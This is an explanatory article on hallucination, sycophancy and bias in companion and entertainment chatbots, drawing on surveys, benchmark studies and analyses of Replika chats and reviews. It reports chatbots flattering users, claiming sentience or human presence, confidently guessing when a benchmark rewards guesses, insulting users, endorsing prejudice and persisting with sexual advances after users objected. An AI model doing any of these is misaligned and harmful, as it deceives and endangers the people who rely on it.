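# False and biased statements by chatbots used for entertainment and companionship

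## The forms that false and biased statements take in open conversation

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most widely used chatbots now run on a chat model, which is a large language model trained to predict text and then adjusted to reply as an assistant or a character. People use chatbots for emails, homework and code, but they also talk to them for fun or company. These conversations usually have no set task and often no right answer. In them, chatbots invent facts, misdescribe themselves, go along with mistaken beliefs and repeat prejudices.

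Some of these conversations take place on companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, which their makers offer mainly as a friend, partner or fictional character. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) distinguishes them from general assistants such as ChatGPT because they maintain a character and a relationship, whereas an assistant's session ends once it has answered a question. But people also use general assistants for emotional support. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, JCOTS, cites British research in which around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Only 5% of the people seeking such support had used a product marketed for companionship, while general assistants accounted for most of the use.

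### How many people talk to chatbots for company or play

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for entertainment and companionship depend heavily on the survey question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* breaks this down by use, with 25% of adults using them for fun or entertainment, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Silberling (2026) reports in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* that 16% of US teenagers use AI for casual conversation.

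*The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classes 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", based on a survey that Elon University ran in May 2026. Much of the gap between this figure and Pew's 4% comes from the definition. The Elon researchers counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing themselves and asking for personal advice. The 27% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many people use chatbots for open conversation, but a poor estimate of how many use them for companionship.

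The use of chatbots for companionship and entertainment looks smaller when measured by messages than by people. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to sort a sample of about a million messages by topic. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9%, and games and role-play for 0.4%. ChatGPT was handling about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, so together those shares come to roughly 60 million messages a day. The topic labels may also miss some idle talk, since in 11% of messages the user expressed a view or a feeling and asked for nothing. The audience has grown since then, and ChatGPT's mobile app reached a billion monthly users in May 2026, according to Sensor Tower (2026).

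Companion apps are far smaller, but their users spend a long time on them. In *Character.AI破产启示录*, 杨 (2026) put Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people a month, each spending about 75 minutes a day on the app. The article examined the company's failure after it filed for bankruptcy protection on October 12, 2026.

### How a chat model is built

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a piece of text roughly three-quarters the length of an English word. Training then adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a one-in-two chance gives a penalty of 0.69 and a one-in-a-hundred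 chance gives 4.6.

Over an enormous body of text, this procedure instils grammar, a great many facts and a good imitation of how people talk. It rewards plausible text, though, and as Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, point out, plausible is a different target from accurate. Many town names could follow the words "I grew up in a small place near", and a program with no childhood can supply any of them. (Why models guess instead of admitting ignorance is a longer story.)

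The second stage turns a text predictor into a chatbot. It usually includes fine-tuning, which here means further training on examples of good conversations. Developers also have people score or compare replies, train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the chatbot toward replies that the second model scores highly. But raters like being agreed with, and *Ask ChatGPT* (Wang and Kantarcioglu, 2025) cites evidence that human raters, and the models that imitate them, sometimes prefer a flattering reply to a truthful one. Training on such ratings can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

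The user talks to the model through a turn-taking program. At every turn, the program gives the model the whole conversation so far and a system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator that the user normally does not see. On a companion app, some of this text describes a persona, meaning the character's name, history, tone and opinions. Some products also have a memory, a store of notes from which the program copies relevant items into the text. The model's internal numbers do not change during the conversation. It produces its replies from its training and the text it is given. If that text describes a nurse from Leeds, a sentence about last night's shift is a likely continuation.

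### What changes when there is no task

Users can check a chatbot's answer to a factual question, but they have nothing to check when it answers "How was your day?" The accurate reply, that a chatbot does not have days, would make the conversation less fun.

Open conversations also run long. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, collected 4,664 chat sessions from 237 Character.AI users, containing 464,687 messages, or about 100 per session. Because the model continues from the earlier messages, an early invention or a dark mood can shape everything after it. Dohnány and colleagues add that companies often test safety on short simulated conversations, whereas real ones can last for days.

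Users also mix pretending with confiding. Zhang and colleagues used language models to label the sessions and found people seeking emotional or social support in 80.3% of them and romantic or intimate role-play in 68.0%, so at least 48% contained both. The participants were volunteers on one platform, so these shares may not hold for other apps, but users of general assistants confide too. In the Elon survey, 39% of AI companion users had told an AI things they would not tell other people. What users confide can remain stored after a product shuts down. In December 2026, Webrazzi's *İflas eden Character.AI, 21 milyon kullanıcının verilerini 10 milyon dolara satabilir* (2026) covered a possible sale of Character.AI's user data, including chat histories. Forty-two state attorneys general opposed the sale.

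### Four kinds of false statement

Hallucination is the usual name for a false statement that a chat model presents as true. In open conversation, it helps to sort hallucinations by subject, because the subject determines who could notice the error.

Some false statements are about the world. Wang and Kantarcioglu give the familiar examples of court cases that never happened and references to academic work that does not exist. In casual conversation, the equivalent might be an invented plot twist in a real television series, which anyone could look up but few people would.

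Other false statements are about the chatbot itself, for example that it is human, that it is conscious, that it holds a professional licence, or that it has just phoned someone on the user's behalf. JCOTS describes a 2026 analysis of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after extended chatbot use. The patterns the analysts identified included false claims of sentience and declarations that the chatbot returned the user's intimate feelings. Because the analysis covered only people who reported severe harm, the logs are good evidence of the form these statements take but not of how common they are.

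A third kind of false statement concerns the user or a shared past. For example, a companion chatbot might greet a returning user with "You still owe me a rematch after Saturday" when they played no game that day. Friends mention things they have done together, so text in the voice of a friend will tend to do the same, and when the memory store supplies no such event, the model can generate a false one. The user is often the only person who could catch the mistake.

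In the last kind, the chatbot affirms a false belief that the user already holds. This is a form of sycophancy, and the reply may add no new falsehood. Dohnány and colleagues simulated it with two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small, now old OpenAI model. One copy played a user whose colleagues had not invited him to lunch and who suspected that they meant to exclude him, and the other played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Over 300 ten-turn conversations, a more paranoid chatbot message predicted a more paranoid user message next (coefficient 0.37), and the influence in the other direction was slightly stronger (0.45).

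This feedback loop is real, but the researchers partly built it in by instructing the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. No human took part. The experiment shows that such a loop can occur, but the Elon survey is a better guide to how often people notice something like it. In that survey, 35% of AI companion users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

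Critics of the word "hallucination" object that a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, whereas a chat model perceives nothing when it makes up a court case. Dohnány and colleagues mention "confabulation" as an alternative. Psychiatrists use that word for filling gaps in memory with invented material, without intent to deceive. It fits a chatbot's imaginary Saturday very well, but is less suited to an imaginary court case. Other writers prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. This term draws attention to the training objective, but the same process also produces correct replies, so the term does not distinguish the false ones. "Hallucination" remains the standard term in research and policy writing, and using it as a label for a kind of output does not imply a theory of what happens inside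 the model.

### When fiction stops being fiction

If a user chooses to talk to a vampire character on Character.AI and it gives its age as 312, the user has not been misled. Inside a story that the user has agreed to, a false statement works like a line in a play, and correcting it would be a nuisance. The statement stays harmless as long as the user can still tell it is made up and does not rely on it outside the story.

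A user can remember that a chatbot's character is invented but forget that what the character says may be false. Someone who knows that "Dr. Hart" is a character may still take the dose that Dr. Hart recommends, because fictional characters often pass on real facts. Although the doctor is invented, the recommendation is a claim about the real world, and the dose may be unsafe.

A chatbot can make a false statement by staying in character after the user has stopped role-playing. For example, a user in the middle of a pretend romance might sincerely ask whether anybody is really there, and the chatbot, still in character, says yes. The wording may not show that the user has stepped outside the story, and few people announce that they have stopped playing. The situation is unlikely to be rare, since sincere requests for support and romantic role-play occur together in so many sessions in the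 data from Zhang and colleagues. It can also develop gradually among people who never intended to role-play. JCOTS cites a six-month interview-style study in which participants often drifted from using a chatbot for tasks into something more intimate.

Nobody knows how many users have lost track of what is fictional. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 11.8% gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Even among people who came mainly for entertainment, 53% used relational language. The researchers caution that companion-like talk can be part of the story, and a person can say "my boyfriend" about a character in roughly the way a player says "my wizard", so these figures probably don't show widespread confusion. A more relevant figure, from Elon, is that 15% of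 AI companion users said their chatbot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality. That may be an undercount, because the people most affected are the least likely to report it.

### Four kinds of bias

Bias is unfair or one-sided treatment of people or views, whether in an openly offensive reply or in a pattern visible only across many replies. Wang and Kantarcioglu define it more narrowly, as output that deviates from the truth, often in the direction of some group's assumptions. That definition leaves out too much for entertainment, where stories can be biased as a group without containing a false claim. If the nurse is a woman in ninety-nine stories out of a hundred, none of the stories contains a false claim about nurses, but the pattern across them is one-sided.

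Offensive statements are the easiest to recognise, since a single reply containing a slur is enough. Chat models can learn such language from popular training datasets, which JCOTS notes contain large quantities of abusive and discriminatory text. On a companion app the target may be the user, and verbal abuse is one of the six categories of harm that researchers found in Replika chats.

Stereotypes in stories and characters take longer to notice. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite research on chatbots that reinforce assumptions about which jobs men and women do. Role-play can easily introduce such stereotypes. A user who asks for "a strict boss" lets the model choose the boss's sex, accent and temper, and the most probable choices tend to be clichés. Those probabilities depend on who wrote the training text. Men produce a disproportionate share of Wikipedia, according to JCOTS, and only around 7%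 of the world's languages are well represented online. Training on human ratings does not necessarily correct the imbalance, because it can overlook the preferences of minorities.

Different treatment of different users is the hardest form of bias to detect from inside a conversation. Two people might type the same complaint about loneliness, but the one who also mentions a diagnosis of schizophrenia might get a cooler, warier reply. Neither would notice the difference, because neither can see the other's conversation. This example is plausible because Dohnány and colleagues list psychiatric stigma and racial prejudice among the biases that chatbots can pick up from their training text. Establishing that it happens requires sending matched messages and comparing the replies.

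Political slant is the kind of bias that people argue about most. Wang and Kantarcioglu collect studies in which ChatGPT leaned liberal and GPT-4 was closer to left-wing values, with a systematic preference for the Democratic Party in the United States. Those results concern older models, and newer ones may lean less or differently. Slant is also harder to measure in open conversation, because a persona can have its own political views and sycophancy pulls replies toward what the user has already said. A conservative and a socialist may each conclude that the same chatbot shares their politics, and a researcher who gives the model a questionnaire without any prior conversation would miss this.

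## Why chat models state falsehoods with confidence

Pre-training rewards plausible text, so a raw text predictor can be expected to make things up. It is less obvious why finished chatbots still do so after fine-tuning, giving a precise wrong answer when they could reply "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a detailed explanation. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

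One explanation is that training on text produces errors about facts the text seldom mentions, and that the tests developers use to compare finished models then reward guessing.

### Errors from training on text

Training only on true text would not prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the task of writing a statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. If the training text does not contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, a model trained on it cannot reliably produce only true ones.

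To make the link exact, they call the set of valid statements V and the set of plausible false ones E. They then imagine a yes/no test in which half the items come from real, error-free text and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as a "yes" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. The result is a lower bound on how often the model produces falsehoods:

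error rate ≥ 2 × (share of yes/no items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, but the true date makes up half the test, so its error rate is one half. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 gives 99.7%, which is also how often the model would be wrong if it had to name a date.

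The factor of two comes from the way the test mixes its items. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model classifies it as valid, the model also generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its share of the test. For true statements that the model rejects, the argument relies on δ, the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and their share of real text. If δ is small, the total probability that the model gives to statements below the threshold is also close to their share of real text. The few true statements there can account for only a little of that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

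A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster who predicts rain about as often as it rains. Pre-training pushes δ toward zero because, if δ is not zero, scaling the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the training penalty.

The yes/no test is easy where there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. For arbitrary facts like this, a pre-trained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an earlier form of this result, which did not account for questions or for "I don't know" as an answer.

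Facts that appear only once in the training data matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from it. The mathematics goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's log belong to species she has logged only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is also about a fifth. The exact theorem subtracts corrections, but they total only about two percentage points with 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples.

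The bound fits the fact that models rarely get country capitals wrong, since training text repeats them constantly. It fits invented academic references less well, because CVs, web pages and other papers usually mention a publication several times. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the analysis published in *Nature*, attributes those errors to the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Facts that appear only once in training text are therefore one of several sources of falsehoods.

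Many of the facts that come up in companionship chats are missing from the training text altogether. For example, it does not record what a particular user did last Saturday, and the chatbot has no personal life to report. Unless the user has supplied the answer, anything the chatbot says about either is a guess.

### Tests that reward guessing

Fine-tuning reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests counteract this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by answering and nothing by abstaining. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by these scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

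"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. WildBench is the closest of the ten to open conversation, but its marking guide may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with invented details.

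The marking also helps explain the confident tone. "30 September" can earn a point while "sometime in autumn" earns none, even if the model has grounds only for the vaguer answer.

Kalai and colleagues propose that test-makers deduct points for errors and state the deduction in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the minimum confidence required to answer. A model that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than t.

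If t is 0.75, for example, the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by guessing, so it should abstain. Under ordinary marking, the same guess would average 0.6.

| Confidence demanded (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for a guess at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary marking) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
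| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

For the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. They added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared its answers and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Under ordinary marking, which counts only right answers, GPT-5 therefore scored seven points lower with the safeguard, even though it made about two-thirds fewer errors.

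When the questions stated the marking rule, the safeguard raised all four models' scores at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used the safeguard to pick the better of two answers and did not abstain. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that a different marking scheme would favour a more cautious system. But Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scheme, so they did not test the prediction that chatbots would make fewer things up if developers adopted it.

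### Is hallucination unavoidable?

Wang and Kantarcioglu cite researchers who argue that nobody can completely eliminate hallucination. This is true in the sense that, as Kalai and Vempala noted, a model that gives every string of text some probability will occasionally produce a false one. That could be as rare as once in a billion replies.

Kalai and colleagues argue that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems and said "I don't know" to everything else. Their lower bound on errors applies to calibrated text predictors, and later training can make a chatbot abstain where such a predictor would make an error.

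This answer is correct, but people wouldn't talk to that program for fun. A stronger form of the objection is that avoiding errors can limit the range of what a model says. Kalai and colleagues cite mathematical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. A narrow range is acceptable in a reference tool, but a chatbot for entertainment is supposed to surprise people, so its developers have more to lose from caution.

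The scoring rule also assumes that somebody has set t, but users rarely tell a companion chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the harm an error does depends on the situation. A made-up acronym, for example, does less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. In casual conversation the right threshold may be close to zero, but it rises if the user mentions medication. A chatbot would have to recognise that change from the conversation, and a test with a stated penalty for errors does not measure whether it can.

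The 2025 analysis sensibly exempts fiction from the aim of removing confident falsehoods, but on a companion app this exemption could cover most of what the chatbot says.

Developers would also have to fix causes other than marking. Wang and Kantarcioglu also list false statements in the training text, fine-tuning on new facts, randomness in choosing each word, and training on human ratings. Training a chatbot to sound warm can affect its accuracy too. The scoring proposal is well argued and would take few resources to adopt, but it would probably remove only part of the problem.

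### How often current models answer wrongly

Some test-makers already deduct points for errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from October 2026, subtracts one point for each wrong answer and adds one for each right answer, equivalent to t = 0.5. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread because it is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers wrongly when it does not have the right answer.

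Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came close with 8%. A model can achieve a low rate by declining to answer when it does not know, so a low rate does not prove wide knowledge.

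A model can know a lot and still often give a wrong answer when it should admit it doesn't know. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported that on the test's earlier version, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, so it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%. Newer models know considerably more. The top accuracy has risen from 57% to 79%, which probably understates the gain because the newer version of the test leaves out questions that had become too easy.

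These tests use isolated questions, but a chat continues over several turns. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) wrote 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and coding for *HALLUHARD*, a test of multi-turn conversations. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside coding, the chatbot had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automatic judge looked up the source and checked whether it supported the claim.

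Claude Opus 4.5 failed this check on 60.0% of claims without web search and 30.2% with it. These averages include coding, where the judge assessed whole replies. The check is stricter than a count of falsehoods because a true claim with the wrong source also fails. Stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.5.

On topics that required citations, error rates rose in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from a first reply reappeared later, and Fan and colleagues argue that the models were building on their own mistakes. In coding, the error rate fell, apparently because the follow-up questions became narrower. Conversations with companion chatbots seldom narrow in that way, so errors are more likely to accumulate in them, although the test did not include such conversations.

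Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions, many about obscure facts or invented things. The models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. This is probably because a real painting in a local gallery leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to prompt a guess. A user may therefore be more likely to get a made-up answer about a little-known local painter than about one who never existed.

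### Web search as a remedy

When a chatbot uses web search, the program around the model sends a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the conversation. The model can then draw on that text and depends less on what it learned in training. This often helps a lot with facts about the world. In the test by Fan and colleagues, web search halved the overall failure rate of Claude Opus 4.5.

With search, chat models were better at finding real sources than at reporting their contents accurately. On the research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the source still did not support the content of 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. In law, the model's failure rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6% with search.

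GPT-5 also did better with search on a Google benchmark. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, it scored 55.8% on questions it had to answer from memory and 77.7% on tasks where it could search. The two parts of the benchmark test different skills, so the difference is only a rough guide to the effect of search. Kalai and colleagues also point out that when a search finds nothing useful, ordinary marking still rewards guessing.

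Search helps much less when the chatbot talks about itself or about a past it claims to share with the user. No web page records whether this chatbot phoned a restaurant a minute ago, or whether the user played chess with it on Saturday. A greeting such as "You still owe me a rematch" is not a question, so the program has no obvious reason to run a search. A standing notice that replies may be false does not show the user which ones are false.

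The operator's own records contain the relevant evidence. A log of the program's actions would show that it made no phone call, and the system prompt can state that the chatbot is software. A shared past is harder to check if the product keeps only selected notes, because a game on Saturday could have happened without being noted. A complete transcript would settle whether it happened, if the operator keeps one and the program checks it.

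A chatbot's memory feature can also preserve something the model made up. If the user plays along with the imaginary chess game, the product might save it as a note, and in the next conversation that note would look exactly like a true one. This would be the same process that Fan and colleagues saw when wrong references reappeared in later turns, but spread over weeks.

### Characters who know too much

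In role-play, a chatbot can make a mistake by saying something true. If it plays a Victorian governess and correctly explains how to reset a phone, it gives her knowledge she could not have. Researchers call this character hallucination, although it is almost the reverse of ordinary hallucination, because the model fails by using knowledge it has.

*CHARM* (2026) tests for such errors. It asks historical characters about modern concepts, and it asks characters about people or things from outside their own story or history. Some questions ask directly whether the character could know about the thing. Others ask for facts about it, with no hint that the character shouldn't know them. The distinction matters because a model might agree that Cleopatra could not have heard of vaccines, but still explain them in her voice when asked how they work.

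*CHARM* also has the model play a character from outside the story and answer questions about that character, to confirm that the model has the relevant knowledge. Without this check, a model that lacked the knowledge would appear to be playing its role well.

A character can also know things about its story that it shouldn't. Suppose a user writes that the butler hid a letter while the countess was away, then asks the countess where it is. The model predicts her reply from the whole conversation, including the part she did not witness. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tests whether a character's speech and choices use a secret that appears in the text but is labeled as unknown to the character. Small changes in formatting affected whether the model followed this label, so an instruction that works in one app may fail in another.

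One remedy is to set out the character's view of events before the model writes her reply, and another is to keep the secret out of the text. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* describes two such systems: ReverieMem, which tags each fact in a novel with the characters who can see it, and MENTOR, which gives each role a separate memory. Both deal with what a character may know, but not with whether the stored events happened.

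Developers train and test role-playing models for consistency with a persona, which can conflict with accuracy. If they reward only consistency, the chatbot will learn to stay in character even when a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person.

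## Replika: harmful statements recorded by users

Luka, a company in San Francisco, launched the companion chatbot Replika in 2017. Each user designs one companion, which appears as an animated figure in its own room, and chooses a relationship such as friend, mentor or romantic partner. Luka reports more than 42 million registered users (Ellerton, 2026, *Are Chatbots Better Partners?*), though many of those accounts may be inactive. Companies normally keep companion chats private, but Replika users have posted tens of thousands of screenshots of their chats online.

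### From screenshots to categories

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 Replika users. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who surveyed Character.AI users.) The excerpts came from screenshots posted between March 2017 and March 2023 on r/replika, the largest Replika forum on Reddit. Software extracted the text, attributing words on the left to Replika and words on the right to the user. Each excerpt came with the user's own post about it.

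Two researchers read 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts. They began with categories from earlier work on AI harms, but these focused on outcomes such as financial loss and did not cover chatbots manipulating their users. The researchers therefore rewrote the list around behaviour, with 13 types in six groups. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then labelled the other 33,390 excerpts. Its agreement with the human labels on the first 2,000 was 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

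In all, 10,371 excerpts (29.3%) contained harmful behaviour, including behaviour that could cause harm but had not upset the user. That share may be too high, because GPT-4o probably applied the labels more freely than the human coders did. The coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), and the difference is too large to be due to chance.

| Group | Share of harmful excerpts | Types within it |
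|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Sexual misconduct 16.3%, antisocial behaviour 10.0%, physical aggression 8.0% |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Disregard 13.2%, control 6.2%, manipulation 3.5%, infidelity 3.0% |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | – |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Verbal abuse 6.4%, biased opinion 3.0% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Substance abuse 4.5%, self-harm and suicide 2.9% |
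| Privacy violations | 4.1% | – |

False statements also appear outside the misinformation group. The researchers counted it as infidelity when a Replika told its user that it had a crush on someone else, and as a privacy violation when another said it had probably sneaked into a house and used a hidden camera. Neither event could have happened. The 18.7% figure therefore probably understates the share of harmful excerpts that contained a false statement.

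### Misinformation

Some of the 1,931 misinformation excerpts concern the outside world. Replika told users that the Earth is flat, and the researchers also found conspiracy beliefs about COVID-19 and vaccination. In one chat it asked whether the user had caught the French Open. The user wasn't sure whether that was tennis or golf, and Replika thought it was golf. Nothing much depended on the answer, but Replika had raised the subject itself, which would make most people assume it knew. (Zhang and colleagues reworded many of the chats to protect users' privacy, so the examples may not match Replika's exact words.)

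Other excerpts contain false statements about the chatbot. Replika wrote "I don't feel like an AI anymore", pretended to be pregnant, and described feeling trapped inside a house. After the last of these, the user asked how self-aware Replikas are. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such statements appear crafted to build intimacy. The screenshots don't show whether they were, and a chat model can produce such lines without anyone at Luka writing them. But Luka chose to present the chatbot as a friend or partner, which makes such lines more likely.

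The study gives one total for misinformation of every kind, so readers can't tell whether Replika was more often wrong about itself or about other topics, such as tennis. False statements about itself seem more serious on a companion app, because they can change what the user believes the relationship is.

### Insults and prejudice

Verbal abuse accounts for 658 excerpts. One user asked what Replika had learned about them, and it replied, "You're a failure." When another user gave a reply a thumbs-down during role-play, Replika swore at them. These users had particular reason to expect kinder replies because Luka had advertised the app as a friend without judgment.

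Another 314 excerpts contain biased opinions. Replika equated being gay with perversion, said that only people with an impossibly low IQ could be autistic, and in one chat called for killing gay and transgender people and "all other minorities". The researchers' definition of this category refers to subtle, systemic bias, but these examples are blatant, probably because a screenshot holds only a few messages, which can show a slur but not a pattern across many replies.

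Some of Replika's prejudiced statements agreed with views the user had already expressed. When one user praised Heinrich Himmler, the head of the Nazi SS, Replika answered "I love him too". Sycophancy of this kind calls for a different remedy from unprovoked insults.

### Who started it

Zhang and colleagues separated such cases by asking who began the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged it. This gives four roles:

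| | Chatbot takes part directly | Chatbot encourages or permits |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot begins | Perpetrator | Instigator |
| User begins | Facilitator | Enabler |

Replika is a perpetrator when it makes an unprompted insult or false claim. It was an instigator when it brought up smoking unasked and called it cool. It was a facilitator when it told a user who wanted to drink heavily, "It would be my pleasure to help you". It was an enabler in the exchange about Himmler and when it replied enthusiastically to a user who had expressed suicidal thoughts.

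The distinction helps in deciding what to fix. Removing abusive text from the training data might reduce unprovoked insults. It would help less with a chatbot that enables harmful behaviour, because that chatbot has to recognise a dangerous message and then disagree with a user it is supposed to please. The researchers also use the roles to assign responsibility. They hold developers most accountable when the chatbot is a perpetrator, and fault the company for missing safeguards when the user starts the harmful behaviour.

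It can be hard to tell from a screenshot whether the user or the chatbot started a harmful exchange, because the user decides where to crop it and an earlier message may have invited the reply. Members of r/replika also played a popular game in which they handed their Replika a virtual gun or knife to see what it would do. Some of the violence in the data therefore came from users testing the software, although that does not make it acceptable that a chatbot acted out a murder in response.

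### What the posts can show

The 29.3% is a share of posted screenshots, so it is a poor estimate of the share among all Replika conversations. Users mostly post chats they find funny, touching or alarming, which may raise the figure. They may also keep the most humiliating exchanges to themselves, which would lower it. Measuring the actual rate would require a random sample of all chats, which outside researchers do not have.

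The posts are better evidence of the kinds of things Replika said. They come from thousands of people using the app in their own way, and they include behaviour that a researcher might not have thought to test for, such as infidelity.

The recorded statements also span several generations of software. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, reconstructed Replika's history from its developers' statements. Early versions relied more on lines written by people. Replika began generating replies with OpenAI's GPT-2 in March 2020, gained access to the larger GPT-3 that June, and stopped using GPT-3 around January 2021. By August 2021 it ran on Luka's own version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on user feedback. An insult from 2018 might therefore have come from a script and one from 2022 from a model's prediction, but the published shares combine them. All of these models were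 far weaker than current ones, which would be unlikely to mistake the French Open for a golf tournament.

Users continued to report hostile replies after March 2023. For *I tell him everything that I do*, Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues read 111 r/replika posts from 2023 and 2024 and 4,401 comments. Users described companions that became dismissive or hostile after software updates, a change they called "post-update blues". One user's Replika declared its love and then immediately began talking about divorce. The sample is too small, and again too selective, to show whether such replies had become rarer.

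### Reviews reporting sexual harassment

Namvarpour and colleagues at Drexel University used app reviews instead of screenshots. They collected 154,315 English reviews of Replika from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. After dropping very short and very long ones, they kept the 35,105 with a negative tone. GPT-3.5 Turbo, another old OpenAI model, marked 1,040 of these as complaints about sexual harassment. Two people checked those and rejected 240, leaving 800. Apart from a test sample of 500, nobody checked the reviews the model did not mark, so the true number of complaints is probably somewhat higher.

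In 177 of the 800 reviews, users described sexual behaviour that persisted despite objections. In 106, they said Replika had sent or requested unwanted photos. Another 85 described failed controls. Replika carried on after users gave replies a thumbs-down, typed "stop", or chose the "brother" setting to avoid flirtation. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors.

The reviews also record damaging false statements by Replika. It told users that it was watching them through their phone's camera, and in one case that it had recorded a video. One reviewer reported that a "person behind" the AI had claimed to have watched them in private. Namvarpour and colleagues regard these claims as probable hallucinations, but some reviewers believed them and warned others that real people were typing the messages. Replika also said yes when users asked whether it was a paedophile. A model that tends to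 agree with users may also agree with an accusation, which a frightened user cannot distinguish from a confession.

Such complaints were a small part of the reviews, peaking at 2.97% of the monthly total in December 2022. Of the 800 complaints, 177 (22%) reported persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. Drexel University's *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?* misleadingly describes this share as "22% of users". The 177 reviews are about 0.1% of all the reviews collected, and that is not a rate among users either, because most users never write a review.

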